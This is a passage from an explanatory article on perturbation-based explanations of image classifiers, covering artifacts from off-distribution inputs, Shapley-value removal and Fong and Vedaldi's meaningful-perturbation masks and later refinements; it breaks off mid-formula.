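# Explanations of black-box models that avoid artifacts: generalisation and the natural input distribution

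## Explaining a model by changing its inputs

Machine-learning models such as neural networks are hard to understand by inspecting their internals. A trained image classifier consists of millions of numbers, and usually no single one represents "dog". Many explanation methods instead change the input, run the model again and infer from the difference in output which parts of the input mattered. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define a black box as a map $f$ from a space of inputs to a space of outputs, typically the product of an opaque learning process. In this sense, even someone who knows every weight of a network can treat it as a black box by considering only which outputs go with which inputs.

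*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gave an early demonstration of this method. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They then slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the probability that the network assigned to the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped significantly when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects in the scene rather than relying only on the surroundings.

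Covering the face with a grey square removes the face, but it also adds a grey square to the picture. The network had probably never seen a dog with a flat grey square for a head, so either change could have caused the drop. For the Pomeranian, the missing face is the more likely cause, because the same square left the top label at "pomeranian" in most other positions, and the label that replaced it named something actually in the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found a case where the added squares were the more likely cause. They blacked out random patches of a photograph of a flatworm and gave the result to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The top label was "crossword puzzle", which fits a scatter of black squares but not a flatworm.

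The natural input distribution, written $p(x)$, is the distribution of the inputs that a model receives in training and in normal use. An input is off-distribution if it has negligible probability in normal use. (Papers also use the terms "out-of-distribution", "OOD" and "off-manifold", the manifold being the thin region of input space where real data lie.) An artifact is a response of the model that an off-distribution input triggers and that does not reflect the model's behaviour in normal use. The label "crossword puzzle" for a patchy flatworm is an artifact, but "tennis ball" for the Pomeranian with the covered face probably isn't, although that input was just as odd. An off-distribution input therefore doesn't guarantee an artifact, but one has to check for it.

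### Removal, step by step

An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature of an input a score for its importance to one prediction. The features may be pixels, patches of an image, words in a sentence or columns in a table. Computing an attribution by removal goes like this:

1. Choose a feature, or a group of features, of the input $x$.
2. Replace it with something supposedly uninformative. The result is a changed input $x'$.
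3. Run the model on $x'$.
4. Compare the two outputs. In the simplest version the score is the drop $f(x) - f(x')$, where $f$ gives the probability of the label in question.

The score can be negative. When Fong and Vedaldi altered a box-shaped region on a truck's back bumper, the network's score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so by this measure the bumper had counted against the label.

Researchers often represent the chosen region as a mask, an array that records how much of each pixel or feature to keep. Zeiler and Fergus moved a fixed mask across the image, while other methods learn the mask by optimisation.

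Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 existing methods that work by removing features, and showed that three choices specify each one. The first is how the method removes features. The second is which behaviour of the model it measures, such as the probability of a label or the size of the model's error. The third is how it condenses the effects of many removals into something a person can read, such as one score per feature. Any combination is possible, which is why the field has so many methods that work in similar ways. Artifacts arise mainly from how a method removes features, because that determines which inputs the model processes.

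### What to put in the gap

Removal would be simple if a model could just do without a feature. Most models can't. A convolutional network, for a long time the standard design for image recognition, slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, and as Jain and colleagues point out, one cannot leave a hole in the grid for the network to ignore. Something has to go there. The usual candidates are these:

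- A constant colour, most often black or grey. The idea behind black is that an input near zero is somehow neutral. Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for this or for the other common fills, and call the choice of black "quite arbitrary" when it covers only part of the image.
- Random noise, drawn afresh for each pixel.
- A blurred copy of the same region. This avoids hard edges, but Covert and colleagues object that it doesn't fully remove anything, since the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. A large, smooth object such as a mountain survives the blur.
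- A mask token, for models that read text. Some language models learn by guessing words hidden behind a special placeholder, and the same placeholder can then stand in for a removed word.
- The dataset mean, that is, the average value of the feature over all the data. For a column of ages this would be the average age.

None of these techniques is sure to remove all the information in a region, or to avoid adding some. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says of its own list of erasing techniques that replacing pixels with a mean or any other fixed value does not necessarily remove information. For example, filling the exact outline of a dog with uniform grey removes every pixel of the dog but leaves its shape for the model to use.

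More elaborate methods use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, which is called infilling, or try many replacement values and average the outputs. The best-known mathematical treatment of attribution relies on this averaging.

### LIME and the Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time can miss important features when the model can rely on others instead. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from either eye. Covering just one eye doesn't change the output, so each eye gets a score of zero. To detect that the eyes matter, a method has to remove features in groups and combine the results.

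LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random subsets of a text's words, or greys out random subsets of an image's patches, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to those outputs, giving more weight to changed inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are presented as the explanation.

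The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among the members. In the attribution setting the features are the players, and the model's output is what they earn. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let the value function $v(S)$ stand for the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

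$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the difference that feature $i$ makes when it joins a group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average contribution of feature $i$ over every order in which one could reveal the features. This gives the dog's eyes equal credit if they are the only two features, because each eye comes first in half of the orderings and gets all the credit in those.

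*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the axioms that single out this way of dividing the total. Features that always contribute equally get equal credit, a feature that never contributes gets none, and adding two games together adds their credits. The credits for one prediction sum to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$, the gap between that prediction and the output with no feature known. Computing the credits exactly requires all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ features, over a million for 20 features, so practical tools use samples or other shortcuts.

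The formula says nothing about where $v$ comes from, and the model can't supply it, because $f$ accepts only complete inputs. Write $x_S$ for the values of the known features and $\bar S$ for the set of missing ones. Two definitions dominate. Marginal removal fills the gap with values from other inputs in the data, whatever the known features happen to be:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

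In words: keep the known features, copy the rest from a randomly drawn input, run the model, and average over many draws. Conditional removal draws only from inputs that agree with what is known:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Marginal and conditional removal can divide credit differently between features. In a made-up example, a lender's files record the same fact twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, so both are 1 in half of the files and both are 0 in the other half. The lender's model uses only the first entry, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For an applicant with $(1, 1)$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide. Under marginal removal, knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 0.5, so $x_1$ gets all of the credit. Under conditional removal, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected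 output rises to 1 and each feature gets 0.25.

Both methods have a fault, and researchers disagree about which is worse. Marginal removal had to run the model on $(0, 1)$, a file that cannot exist. Conditional removal used only real files, but it gave half of the credit to an entry that the model ignores.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent of one another. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, and neither are height and weight. The definitions are easy to confuse because one popular method, SHAP, involves both. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. To compute them, they allowed the simplifying assumption that the features are independent, which turns the conditional average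 into the marginal one. If the model is also assumed to be linear, averaging over many replacements gives the same result as replacing each missing feature with its mean. This gives some justification for using the dataset mean, but neither assumption holds for a neural network applied to photographs.

### What training leaves open

The lender will never receive a file reading $(0, 1)$, but the model still gives an output for it. This is a problem because training did almost nothing to determine that output.

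Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error on examples drawn from $p(x)$. An input with negligible probability contributes almost nothing to that average, so two models can differ greatly there and still fit the data equally well. For example, the lender's model $f$ and the model $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5(x_1 - x_2)$ give the same output on every real file, because $x_1 - x_2$ is always zero, so no number of real files could favour one model over the other. On $(0, 1)$, however, $f$ gives 0 and $g$ gives $-5$.

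Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, make the general argument that whenever the features in the data obey a constraint, adding that constraint to the model's formula can give a different function that behaves identically on the data. Marginal removal routinely breaks such constraints. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. When marginal removal replaces the 6 in the row $(2, 3, 6)$ with a value from elsewhere, the model may have to process $(2, 3, -1)$. The model never saw a row like that in training, but its output there still goes into the explanation of $(2, 3, 6)$.

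Although loosely constrained, a model's behaviour on inputs that are unlikely under $p(x)$ is not arbitrary. A network's design and training favour some functions over others, which is presumably why a photograph with a grey square on it often still gets a sensible label. But high accuracy on a test set is weak evidence that the model handles such inputs well, because the test examples normally come from $p(x)$ too.

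The best-known case is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong after getting the original right. Fong and Vedaldi treat inputs that make networks produce nonsensical outputs as a warning for explanation methods, because these inputs can look natural but almost never occur in normal operation.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does. Fong and Vedaldi argue that the meaning of an explanation depends in large part on the meaning of the changes made to the input. A loan applicant who asks why the model turned her down is asking about files like hers. An engineer who wants to know what the function computes may accept $(0, 1)$ as a test, because $f$ has a value there whether or not such a file could exist, and that value shows that the model ignores $x_2$. Both want an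 accurate description of the same model, but they could disagree about whether a given attribution is accurate because they differ on which inputs an explanation may use, which has to be decided before choosing a method.

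## The 2017 proposal by Fong and Vedaldi

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a black box responds to certain inputs, so the choice of inputs is part of the definition. Such a rule can be right or wrong, so one can measure its accuracy just as one measures the model's. They credit the idea of explanations as predictors to a 2015 workshop paper by Turner, and extend it from classification to other kinds of behaviour. Their experiments used image classifiers published between 2012 and 2015, mainly GoogLeNet, so the numerical results are dated, but the reasoning about artifacts doesn't depend on those networks.

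### Explanations as predictions

Suppose $f$ is a classifier that outputs $+1$ if an image contains a robin and $-1$ if it doesn't. Let $\mathcal{X}_c$ be the set of all robin images. The simplest rule about $f$ is

$$Q_1(x; f) = \{x \in \mathcal{X}_c \Leftrightarrow f(x) = +1\},$$

which means that $f$ outputs $+1$ for pictures of robins and for nothing else. No real classifier is perfect, so the rule will be false for some images. Fong and Vedaldi measure its faithfulness by how often that happens:

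$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - \delta_{Q_1(x;f)}\bigr].$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 when the rule holds for an image and 0 when it doesn't. If the rule fails for 3 images in 100, $\mathcal{L}_1$ is 0.03, and a lower value means a more faithful explanation. Computing $\mathcal{L}_1$ involves averaging over images, and Fong and Vedaldi point out that the rule implicitly requires a distribution $p(x)$ over them. The same rule about the same model can therefore be faithful for ordinary photographs but unfaithful for photographs with grey squares on them.

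The robin rule teaches us little, because $\mathcal{L}_1$ is simply the classifier's error rate. Other rules are less obvious. One might suspect that rotating an image never changes the output:

$$Q_2(x, x'; f) = \{x \sim_{\text{rot}} x' \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x')\},$$

where $x \sim_{\text{rot}} x'$ means that one image is a rotated copy of the other. To test this rule, one has to average over pairs that really are rotations of each other. Two photographs drawn independently practically never are, so without this restriction the rule would come out true for every model.

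If explanations are predictors, a computer can search for good ones in the way it searches for good models. Given a pool $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible rules, Fong and Vedaldi propose to solve

$$\min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(Q) + \lambda \mathcal{R}(Q).$$

Here $\ell_i(Q)$ is the rule's error on the $i$-th of $n$ inputs drawn from $p(x)$, so the first term is the rule's average error. The regulariser $\mathcal{R}(Q)$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises unwanted rules. It is meant to help the rule hold beyond the $n$ samples and to favour rules simple enough for a person to understand.

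A simple, accurate rule can still give almost no information. For example, "Rotating the image by at most $\theta$ degrees doesn't change the output" is always true for $\theta = 0$. Fong and Vedaldi therefore suggest $\mathcal{R} = -\theta$, which favours rules that cover larger angles. They also note that this example is flawed because small rotations add up. If no one-degree rotation changes a model's output, a 90-degree rotation can't change it either. One would therefore have to measure the angle from an upright position or allow the output to change slowly.

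### From a rule to a mask

A local explanation is a rule about the inputs near one particular input $x_0$. The obvious candidate is the first-order approximation

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \langle \nabla f(x_0),\, x - x_0 \rangle,$$

in which the gradient $\nabla f(x_0)$ gives the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. An earlier method, which Vedaldi had helped to develop, displays this gradient as a map of the important pixels. Fong and Vedaldi show that the method breaks down for the simplest model there is. If $f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$, the gradient is $w$ for every image, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of a blank wall get the same map.

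Fong and Vedaldi trace the failure to the fact that the gradient covers small displacements in any direction. Suppose we only allow changes that delete parts of the image, and model deletion by multiplying each pixel by a mask value. The derivative with respect to the mask is then $w \odot x_0$, the product of weight and pixel value at each position. This product depends on the image and is large where the weight and the pixel value are both large.

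For neural networks they replaced the derivative with actual deletions. Let $m(u) = 1$ mean that the mask keeps pixel $u$ and $m(u) = 0$ that it removes the pixel completely, with values in between for partial removal. Fong and Vedaldi tried three edits: a constant colour, noise and blur. With the first two, pixel $u$ of the changed input $\Phi(x_0; m)$ has the value

$$m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,r(u),$$

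where the replacement $r(u)$ is either one average colour for the whole image or random noise. With blur, the pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings, and the weights come from a Gaussian of width

$$\sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1 - m(u)), \qquad \sigma_0 = 10 \text{ pixels}.$$

The published blur formula has $\sigma_0 m(u)$ where it should have $\sigma_0(1 - m(u))$. As printed, a mask value of 1 blurs the pixel the most, whereas in the other two edits it leaves the pixel unchanged. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) later used a formula that matches the corrected version.

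The task is now to find the smallest region whose removal makes the network miss the object. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game:

$$m^* = \underset{m \in [0,1]^{\Lambda}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lambda \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)).$$

$\Lambda$ is the grid of pixels and $f_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to the label $c$. The first term adds up how much the mask removes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much deleting a pixel must lower the probability to be worthwhile. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the drop must exceed 0.0001. The preservation game is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep the probability high, by minimising $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$.

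Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, from about the same time, call the two solutions the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. The two regions can look very different. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region left only one seal visible, including parts of a face with whiskers. Dabkowski and Gal think even a human would find the remaining image hard to recognise, but the classifier was over 90% confident of "seal". The smallest destroying region was much larger and removed the evidence for all the seals.

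### How the search goes wrong

Fong and Vedaldi show two cases where the search found a mask that ruined the prediction without removing the object. In the first, the optimised mask added intricate swirls along the rim of a cup of espresso, and GoogLeNet's probability for espresso fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000. In the second, the mask put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky behind a maypole but left the pole in place, and the probability for maypole fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000. Taken as an explanation, the second mask would mean that GoogLeNet recognises a maypole by the sky behind it.

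The formula for the deletion game explains why this happens. The search uses gradient descent, which changes the mask in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the total fastest. It will lower $m(u)$ wherever

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial m(u)} > \lambda,$$

that is, wherever removing a little of pixel $u$ lowers the probability by more than the price. Nothing in this condition refers to objects. A pixel of sky counts as much as a pixel of the pole if it has the same effect on the output.

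The effects can also be tiny, because there are so many pixels. A typical input for GoogLeNet has $224 \times 224 = 50{,}176$. Suppose that fading each pixel by 4% lowers the probability by 0.00002. A person would hardly notice the change, but if the effects added up, fading all of the pixels would remove the entire probability, for a penalty of about 0.2 when $\lambda = 0.0001$. Dabkowski and Gal give a real example of such a mask, which changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stopped the classifier from recognising the cat.

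Searching for a mask that lowers the model's score is essentially how people make adversarial examples, and Fong and Vedaldi describe the two searches as complementary. A slide in Vedaldi (2019), *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution*, reads "Adversarial perturbations attract gradient descent". Zeiler and Fergus's grey square could trigger an artifact only by accident, since nobody had shaped it to lower the score. An optimised mask is the one with the lowest score that the search could find for its size, so if an artifact can lower the score with a smaller mask than deleting the object requires, the search will tend to settle on the artifact.

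Fong and Vedaldi also found that using a constant colour or noise as the fill creates artifacts more easily than blur does, through sharp colour contrasts. With a constant colour, the mask can set each pixel to any colour between its original and the fill, independently of its neighbours, which is enough to draw lines, whereas blur can only mix a pixel with its surroundings.

### The two remedies

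Fong and Vedaldi wanted to describe networks under normal operating conditions, though they granted that artifacts are interesting in themselves. Their first remedy follows from treating explanations as predictors. A good predictor generalises, so an explanation shouldn't depend on the exact details of one mask. They therefore shift the mask relative to the image by a small random amount, called jitter, and minimise the average score over the shifts. A pattern that works only when aligned with exact pixels will lose its effect.

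The second remedy concerns the changes themselves. Fong and Vedaldi argue that a mask tailored to a network's quirks isn't representative of natural changes, and that a mask with a simple, regular structure can't be tailored in this way. They enforce the simplicity twice, with a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values (the total-variation penalty) and by optimising a coarse mask that they then enlarge. The objective becomes

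$$\min_{m} \; \lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{u} \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau);\, M))\bigr].$$

The first term still penalises deletion. The second is the total-variation penalty, where $\nabla m(u)$ is the difference between a mask value and its neighbours. The third is the network's score, averaged over random shifts $\tau$, where $M$ is the enlarged and smoothed version of the coarse mask $m$. Fong and Vedaldi describe the jitter as moving the mask, but the formula moves the image. The difference should be slight, because both shift the mask relative to the image.

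By default, $m$ has $28 \times 28$ values and is enlarged by a factor of 8 to the full 224 pixels per side, so the search optimises 784 values instead of 50,176. A further blur of width 5 smooths the edges between the enlarged cells. The jitter is a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3, and the search takes 300 steps with $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$. With this value of $\beta$, gradual transitions are penalised much less than sharp edges. In one dimension, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring cells has a penalty of $1^3 = 1$, whereas a ramp of four equal steps has a penalty of $4 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/16$.

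The search begins with a disc in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the score by 99%. Fong and Vedaldi explain in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* that they softened the disc's edge so that the disc itself wouldn't trigger artifacts.

Fong and Vedaldi report no experiment that removes the remedies one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The total-variation penalty was already on in both failures. The maypole mask used the default values of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$, so that penalty alone didn't keep the marks out of the sky. That mask differed from the default in using a constant colour instead of blur and in lowering the scores of the top five labels at once. Its published settings don't mention jitter or the size of the mask. Most of the improvement may have come from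 the coarse mask and the switch to blur, since a mask made of smoothed 8-pixel cells hardly changes when it moves by 3 pixels.

### What the masks showed

With the remedies in place, many of the masks covered sensible parts of the image, and a few covered surprising ones. In one photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by manually blurring boxes in the image. Blurring the jar lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" from 0.610 to 0.351, while blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They suspected that the training pictures for this label contained more spoons than jars, and this appeared to be true of the pictures they looked at.

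They did the same for the truck whose score rose to 0.850 when they altered its back bumper. Another attribution method, contrastive excitation backprop, had highlighted that bumper. A box based on the learned mask, which covered the upper half of the truck, lowered the score from 0.717 to 0.018. These checks are better evidence than the masks, because a plain box lacks the fine structure that artifacts like the espresso one depend on. But a blurred box is still unusual in a photograph.

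Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether the masks generalise to edits not used in the search. They blurred each mask further and applied a threshold, so that it kept or removed each pixel entirely. They applied these simplified masks to 5,000 ImageNet images, using blur, constant colour and noise in turn. As the threshold rose, GoogLeNet's score dropped quickly for all three edits. A mask that worked only because of its exact shading, or only with blur, would have failed this test.

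The test, however, lacks a control for the size of the removed region. Raising the threshold removes more of the image, and removing enough of any image will ruin the prediction. Testing random regions of the same size would have shown how much of the drop came from choosing the right place. A separate experiment partly compensates for this. For seven attribution methods, Fong and Vedaldi looked for the smallest box that, when blurred, suppressed the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%, and on average their masks gave the smallest boxes. That comparison somewhat favoured their method, because they had also optimised the masks using blur.

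One of their experiments comes closer to a rule in the sense of the robin example, because it tested a prediction about many images that could have failed. Looking at masks for animals, they suspected that faces mattered more to the network than feet. They tested this on 3,558 images from 76 classes of animals, in which other researchers had marked the eyes and feet. In every class, the masks removed more on average at the eyes than at the feet. The ratio between the two was 3.82 for tigers and 1.07 for bison.

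Fong and Vedaldi also ran the method on adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered images. The resulting masks looked abnormal, and a second network learned to tell clean images from adversarial ones with 93.6% accuracy from the masks alone. Blurring the adversarial images according to their masks restored the attacked network's original top label in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. These results cover only one attack of the period, so they aren't evidence of a general defence.

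### Where the argument is weak

Fong and Vedaldi wanted to simulate "naturalistic or plausible" effects, but they had no access to the process that generates images, so they replaced parts of the image with a constant colour, noise or blur. None of these produces a natural photograph. Blur comes closest, because lenses do put parts of a scene out of focus, but photographers usually blur the background, while the deletion game blurs the subject. Later methods used generative models to fill in the missing content.

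The claim about simple masks also has a gap, because a mask with a simple shape can still produce an unnatural image. The black squares on Jain and colleagues' flatworm were simple shapes, yet they produced an artifact. Smooth, coarse masks protect against artifacts that need a finely tuned pattern, but not against those that a plain block of colour or a patch of blur triggers without any tuning.

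Similarly, the general formula tests generalisation by averaging over inputs drawn from $p(x)$, but the final objective averages only over shifts of one photograph by a few pixels. A mask that does well on this average is robust to small misalignments, which is useful, but the average does not measure how the network treats other photographs of maypoles.

The penalties also remove some real evidence from the maps. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method gave no useful maps for very small objects, and they attributed this to the penalties on area and total variation. This lowered the method's score in the pointing game, where a method scores a hit if the strongest point of its map lies on the object. On about 20,000 images from the COCO dataset, the learned masks scored 37.49%, while sliding a blurred disc over the image, with no optimisation, scored 45.41%. They took this as a sign that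 blur was a sound choice even if their implementation performed poorly, but the disc beat the traditional square of average colour, which scored 44.50%, by less than one point.

Telling a failure from a discovery is harder, because the mask alone doesn't show which it is. The supplement by Fong and Vedaldi lists as a failure a mask that highlighted the grass in a picture of a fence. When another mask highlighted a spoon instead of chocolate sauce, they treated it as a finding about the training data. For the spoon, at least, they had also blurred the objects separately and looked at other pictures. The fence mask lowered the scores of five labels at once, so the grass may well have been evidence for one of the other four.

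### Training a network to draw the masks

Dabkowski and Gal use the term "introduced evidence" for whatever a fill adds to the picture. A green fill, for example, may look like grass and raise the probability of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes.

Fong and Vedaldi varied the fill at random so that no mask could rely on a particular one. Half the time they replaced the removed region with a strongly blurred version of the image, and otherwise with a random colour plus noise. They also combined the two games in one objective, under which the classifier should recognise the object from the kept region but not from the rest.

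Dabkowski and Gal's larger change was to train a second network to produce masks, instead of optimising a separate mask for each image. They argue that separately optimised masks overfit the image and don't capture the classifier's general behaviour, and that the heavy smoothing needed to prevent artifacts makes the masks blurry. Their network, trained on 250,000 ImageNet images, produces a mask for any image in a single pass, at over 100 images per second. In principle it could also learn to produce adversarial masks, but they found this difficult in practice. They suggest that the network acts as a kind of regulariser, since it produces some patterns more readily than others. This approach is arguably closer than Fong and Vedaldi's own method to their general formula, because the average now runs over many natural images.

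The masks from the trained network were sharper and fitted the objects better. When Dabkowski and Gal drew boxes around the highlighted regions, the boxes missed the labelled object in 36.9% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 masks. But this test measures how well a mask covers the object, and a faithful mask shouldn't cover the whole object if the classifier relies only on the face. Fong and Vedaldi had already said that they didn't expect a method that looks for minimal parts to be especially competitive on this test.

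The masks may also reflect what the second network had already learned about objects. It contained a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so it could find a dog without using the classifier it was supposed to explain. Dabkowski and Gal saw a similar shortcut during training. When they always supplied the correct label, the network masked the dominant object in the picture regardless of the label. They fixed this by supplying a false label 30% of the time. However, the masks did vary with the classifier, and were larger for the older AlexNet than for GoogLeNet or ResNet-50. In a test on small images, a masking network without prior training also produced clear masks.

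### Extremal perturbations

Two years later, Fong and Vedaldi, working with Mandela Patrick, criticised their own objective. It adds up a probability, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Fong and colleagues note that different weights give different masks, and that there is no clear way to compare them. This problem had already appeared in the 2017 experiments, where the tests on locating objects used different weights from the rest.

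Their solution was to fix the area in advance. For a fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the mask that keeps exactly this fraction and gives the highest score:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Lambda|}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)),$$

where $|\Lambda|$ is the number of pixels and $f_c$ is now the network's raw score, before its conversion into a probability. $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of masks that are smooth by construction. Repeating the search for several areas gives the smallest area $a^*$ at which the score reaches a chosen level, such as the score of the unchanged photograph. Fong and colleagues call the mask at $a^*$ an extremal perturbation, because no smaller mask is sufficient.

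To enforce the area, they sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with an equally long list of zeros followed by ones, in which the share of ones is $a$. They penalise any deviation so heavily that the penalty works as a constraint. To make the masks smooth, they build each one from overlapping soft bumps and give every pixel roughly the highest value among them, so the mask can't change faster than a single bump does. The new objective keeps simple masks, one of the two remedies from 2017, as a hard requirement and still uses blur, but it omits the other remedy, jitter.

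In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* (2019), Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi acknowledge flaws in the older masks. These always formed one connected region, so they couldn't pick out two separate objects of the same kind, and some were speckled or missed the object altogether. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the old masks explained GoogLeNet and the new ones VGG16. In the pointing game on VGG16, the new method scored highest on PASCAL (88.0%) and second highest on COCO (51.5%), behind the gradient-based method Grad-CAM (54.2%).

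The claim that no smaller mask would be sufficient depends on how well the search works. Gradient descent may miss the best mask of a given size, and in most experiments Fong and colleagues tried just six areas between 5% and 80%. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, however, keeping a larger region never lowered the score while the area was below $a^*$. One would expect this if the masks were adding real evidence bit by bit.

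The proposal doesn't rule out artifacts. In a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole photograph. Vedaldi warns on a slide that suppressing the background "may overdrive the network". The background may have contained evidence against a porcupine, or a sharp animal in a heavily blurred scene may push the score to a level that ordinary photographs of porcupines don't reach. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the score alone.

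## The case for judging an explanation as a predictor

When two explanations fit the same picture equally well, as with the porcupine, one can test them on other inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A program translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Researchers find a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form. In the toy training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit every training sentence equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the program infers gender from profession, which its developers may want to correct. If it detects men, the program merely translates a gender that the sentence contains. Only new sentences, such as one about a female doctor, can distinguish the two explanations.

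An explanation can fit the input it explains perfectly and still be uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers an "explanation" that only repeats the model's output $f(x_0)$ for the input $x_0$. It is perfectly faithful and specific to the input, but the person who asked for it already knew the output.

A good fit is also weak evidence when a method has many ways to achieve it. A mask with a separate value for every pixel has tens of thousands of numbers that the search can adjust to lower a single score, so it would be surprising if no mask succeeded. Machine learning researchers would call this overfitting and ask for results on new data.

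Scientists in other fields also judge explanations by their predictions. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an orchid Darwin examined in 1862, which held its nectar at the end of a spur nearly 30 cm long. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach it, and biologists found the moth over four decades later. A correct prediction about unseen data justifies more confidence than a description of data already seen. Biderman and colleagues want theories of how training shapes models to meet this standard, but it also suits explanations of finished models.

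### What an explanation can generalise over

Fong and Vedaldi's general formula and their jitter both test generalisation, but they make very different demands. At least four kinds are worth keeping apart:

- Small shifts of the same input. If a mask loses its effect when it moves by two pixels, the effect depended on exact alignment. This test is cheap, but plenty of artifacts would survive it. The black squares that turned a flatworm into a crossword puzzle would probably do so one pixel further left.
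- Other kinds of edit. A region that matters when blurred should also matter under grey or noise. This exposes effects peculiar to one fill, but not those that all unnatural fills have in common.
- Other natural inputs. Fong and Vedaldi's claim that GoogLeNet relies more on animals' faces than on their feet is of this kind. One can't test the mask for a single photograph in this way until someone specifies which other photographs it should apply to.
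- Other distributions. Here the claim has to hold for inputs that the model rarely or never met in training, such as the sentence about the female doctor.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. For the lender whose files contain the same entry twice, the rule "the model averages the two entries" predicts the model's output correctly on every real file but fails on $(0, 1)$.

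The demand for other distributions is also in tension with Fong and Vedaldi's second remedy, keeping the changes natural. A sentence about a female doctor is off-distribution for the toy translator, so the translator's response could be an artifact. That response is still worth knowing if users will send such sentences.

### When an explanation carries information

For some years, researchers have looked for a mathematical link between explanation and generalisation. AIhub's *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021) describes an attempt that uses a measure of complexity to connect the two, for explanations that approximate a model near one input. Günther and colleagues instead use complexity to ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

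Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the model might be, given what one knows beforehand. It could contain all decision trees of depth three, or all differentiable functions. Seeing the prediction $f(x_0)$ rules out every function with a different output at $x_0$. Seeing the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ as well rules out those with a different explanation. The functions that remain are

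$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} \mid g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

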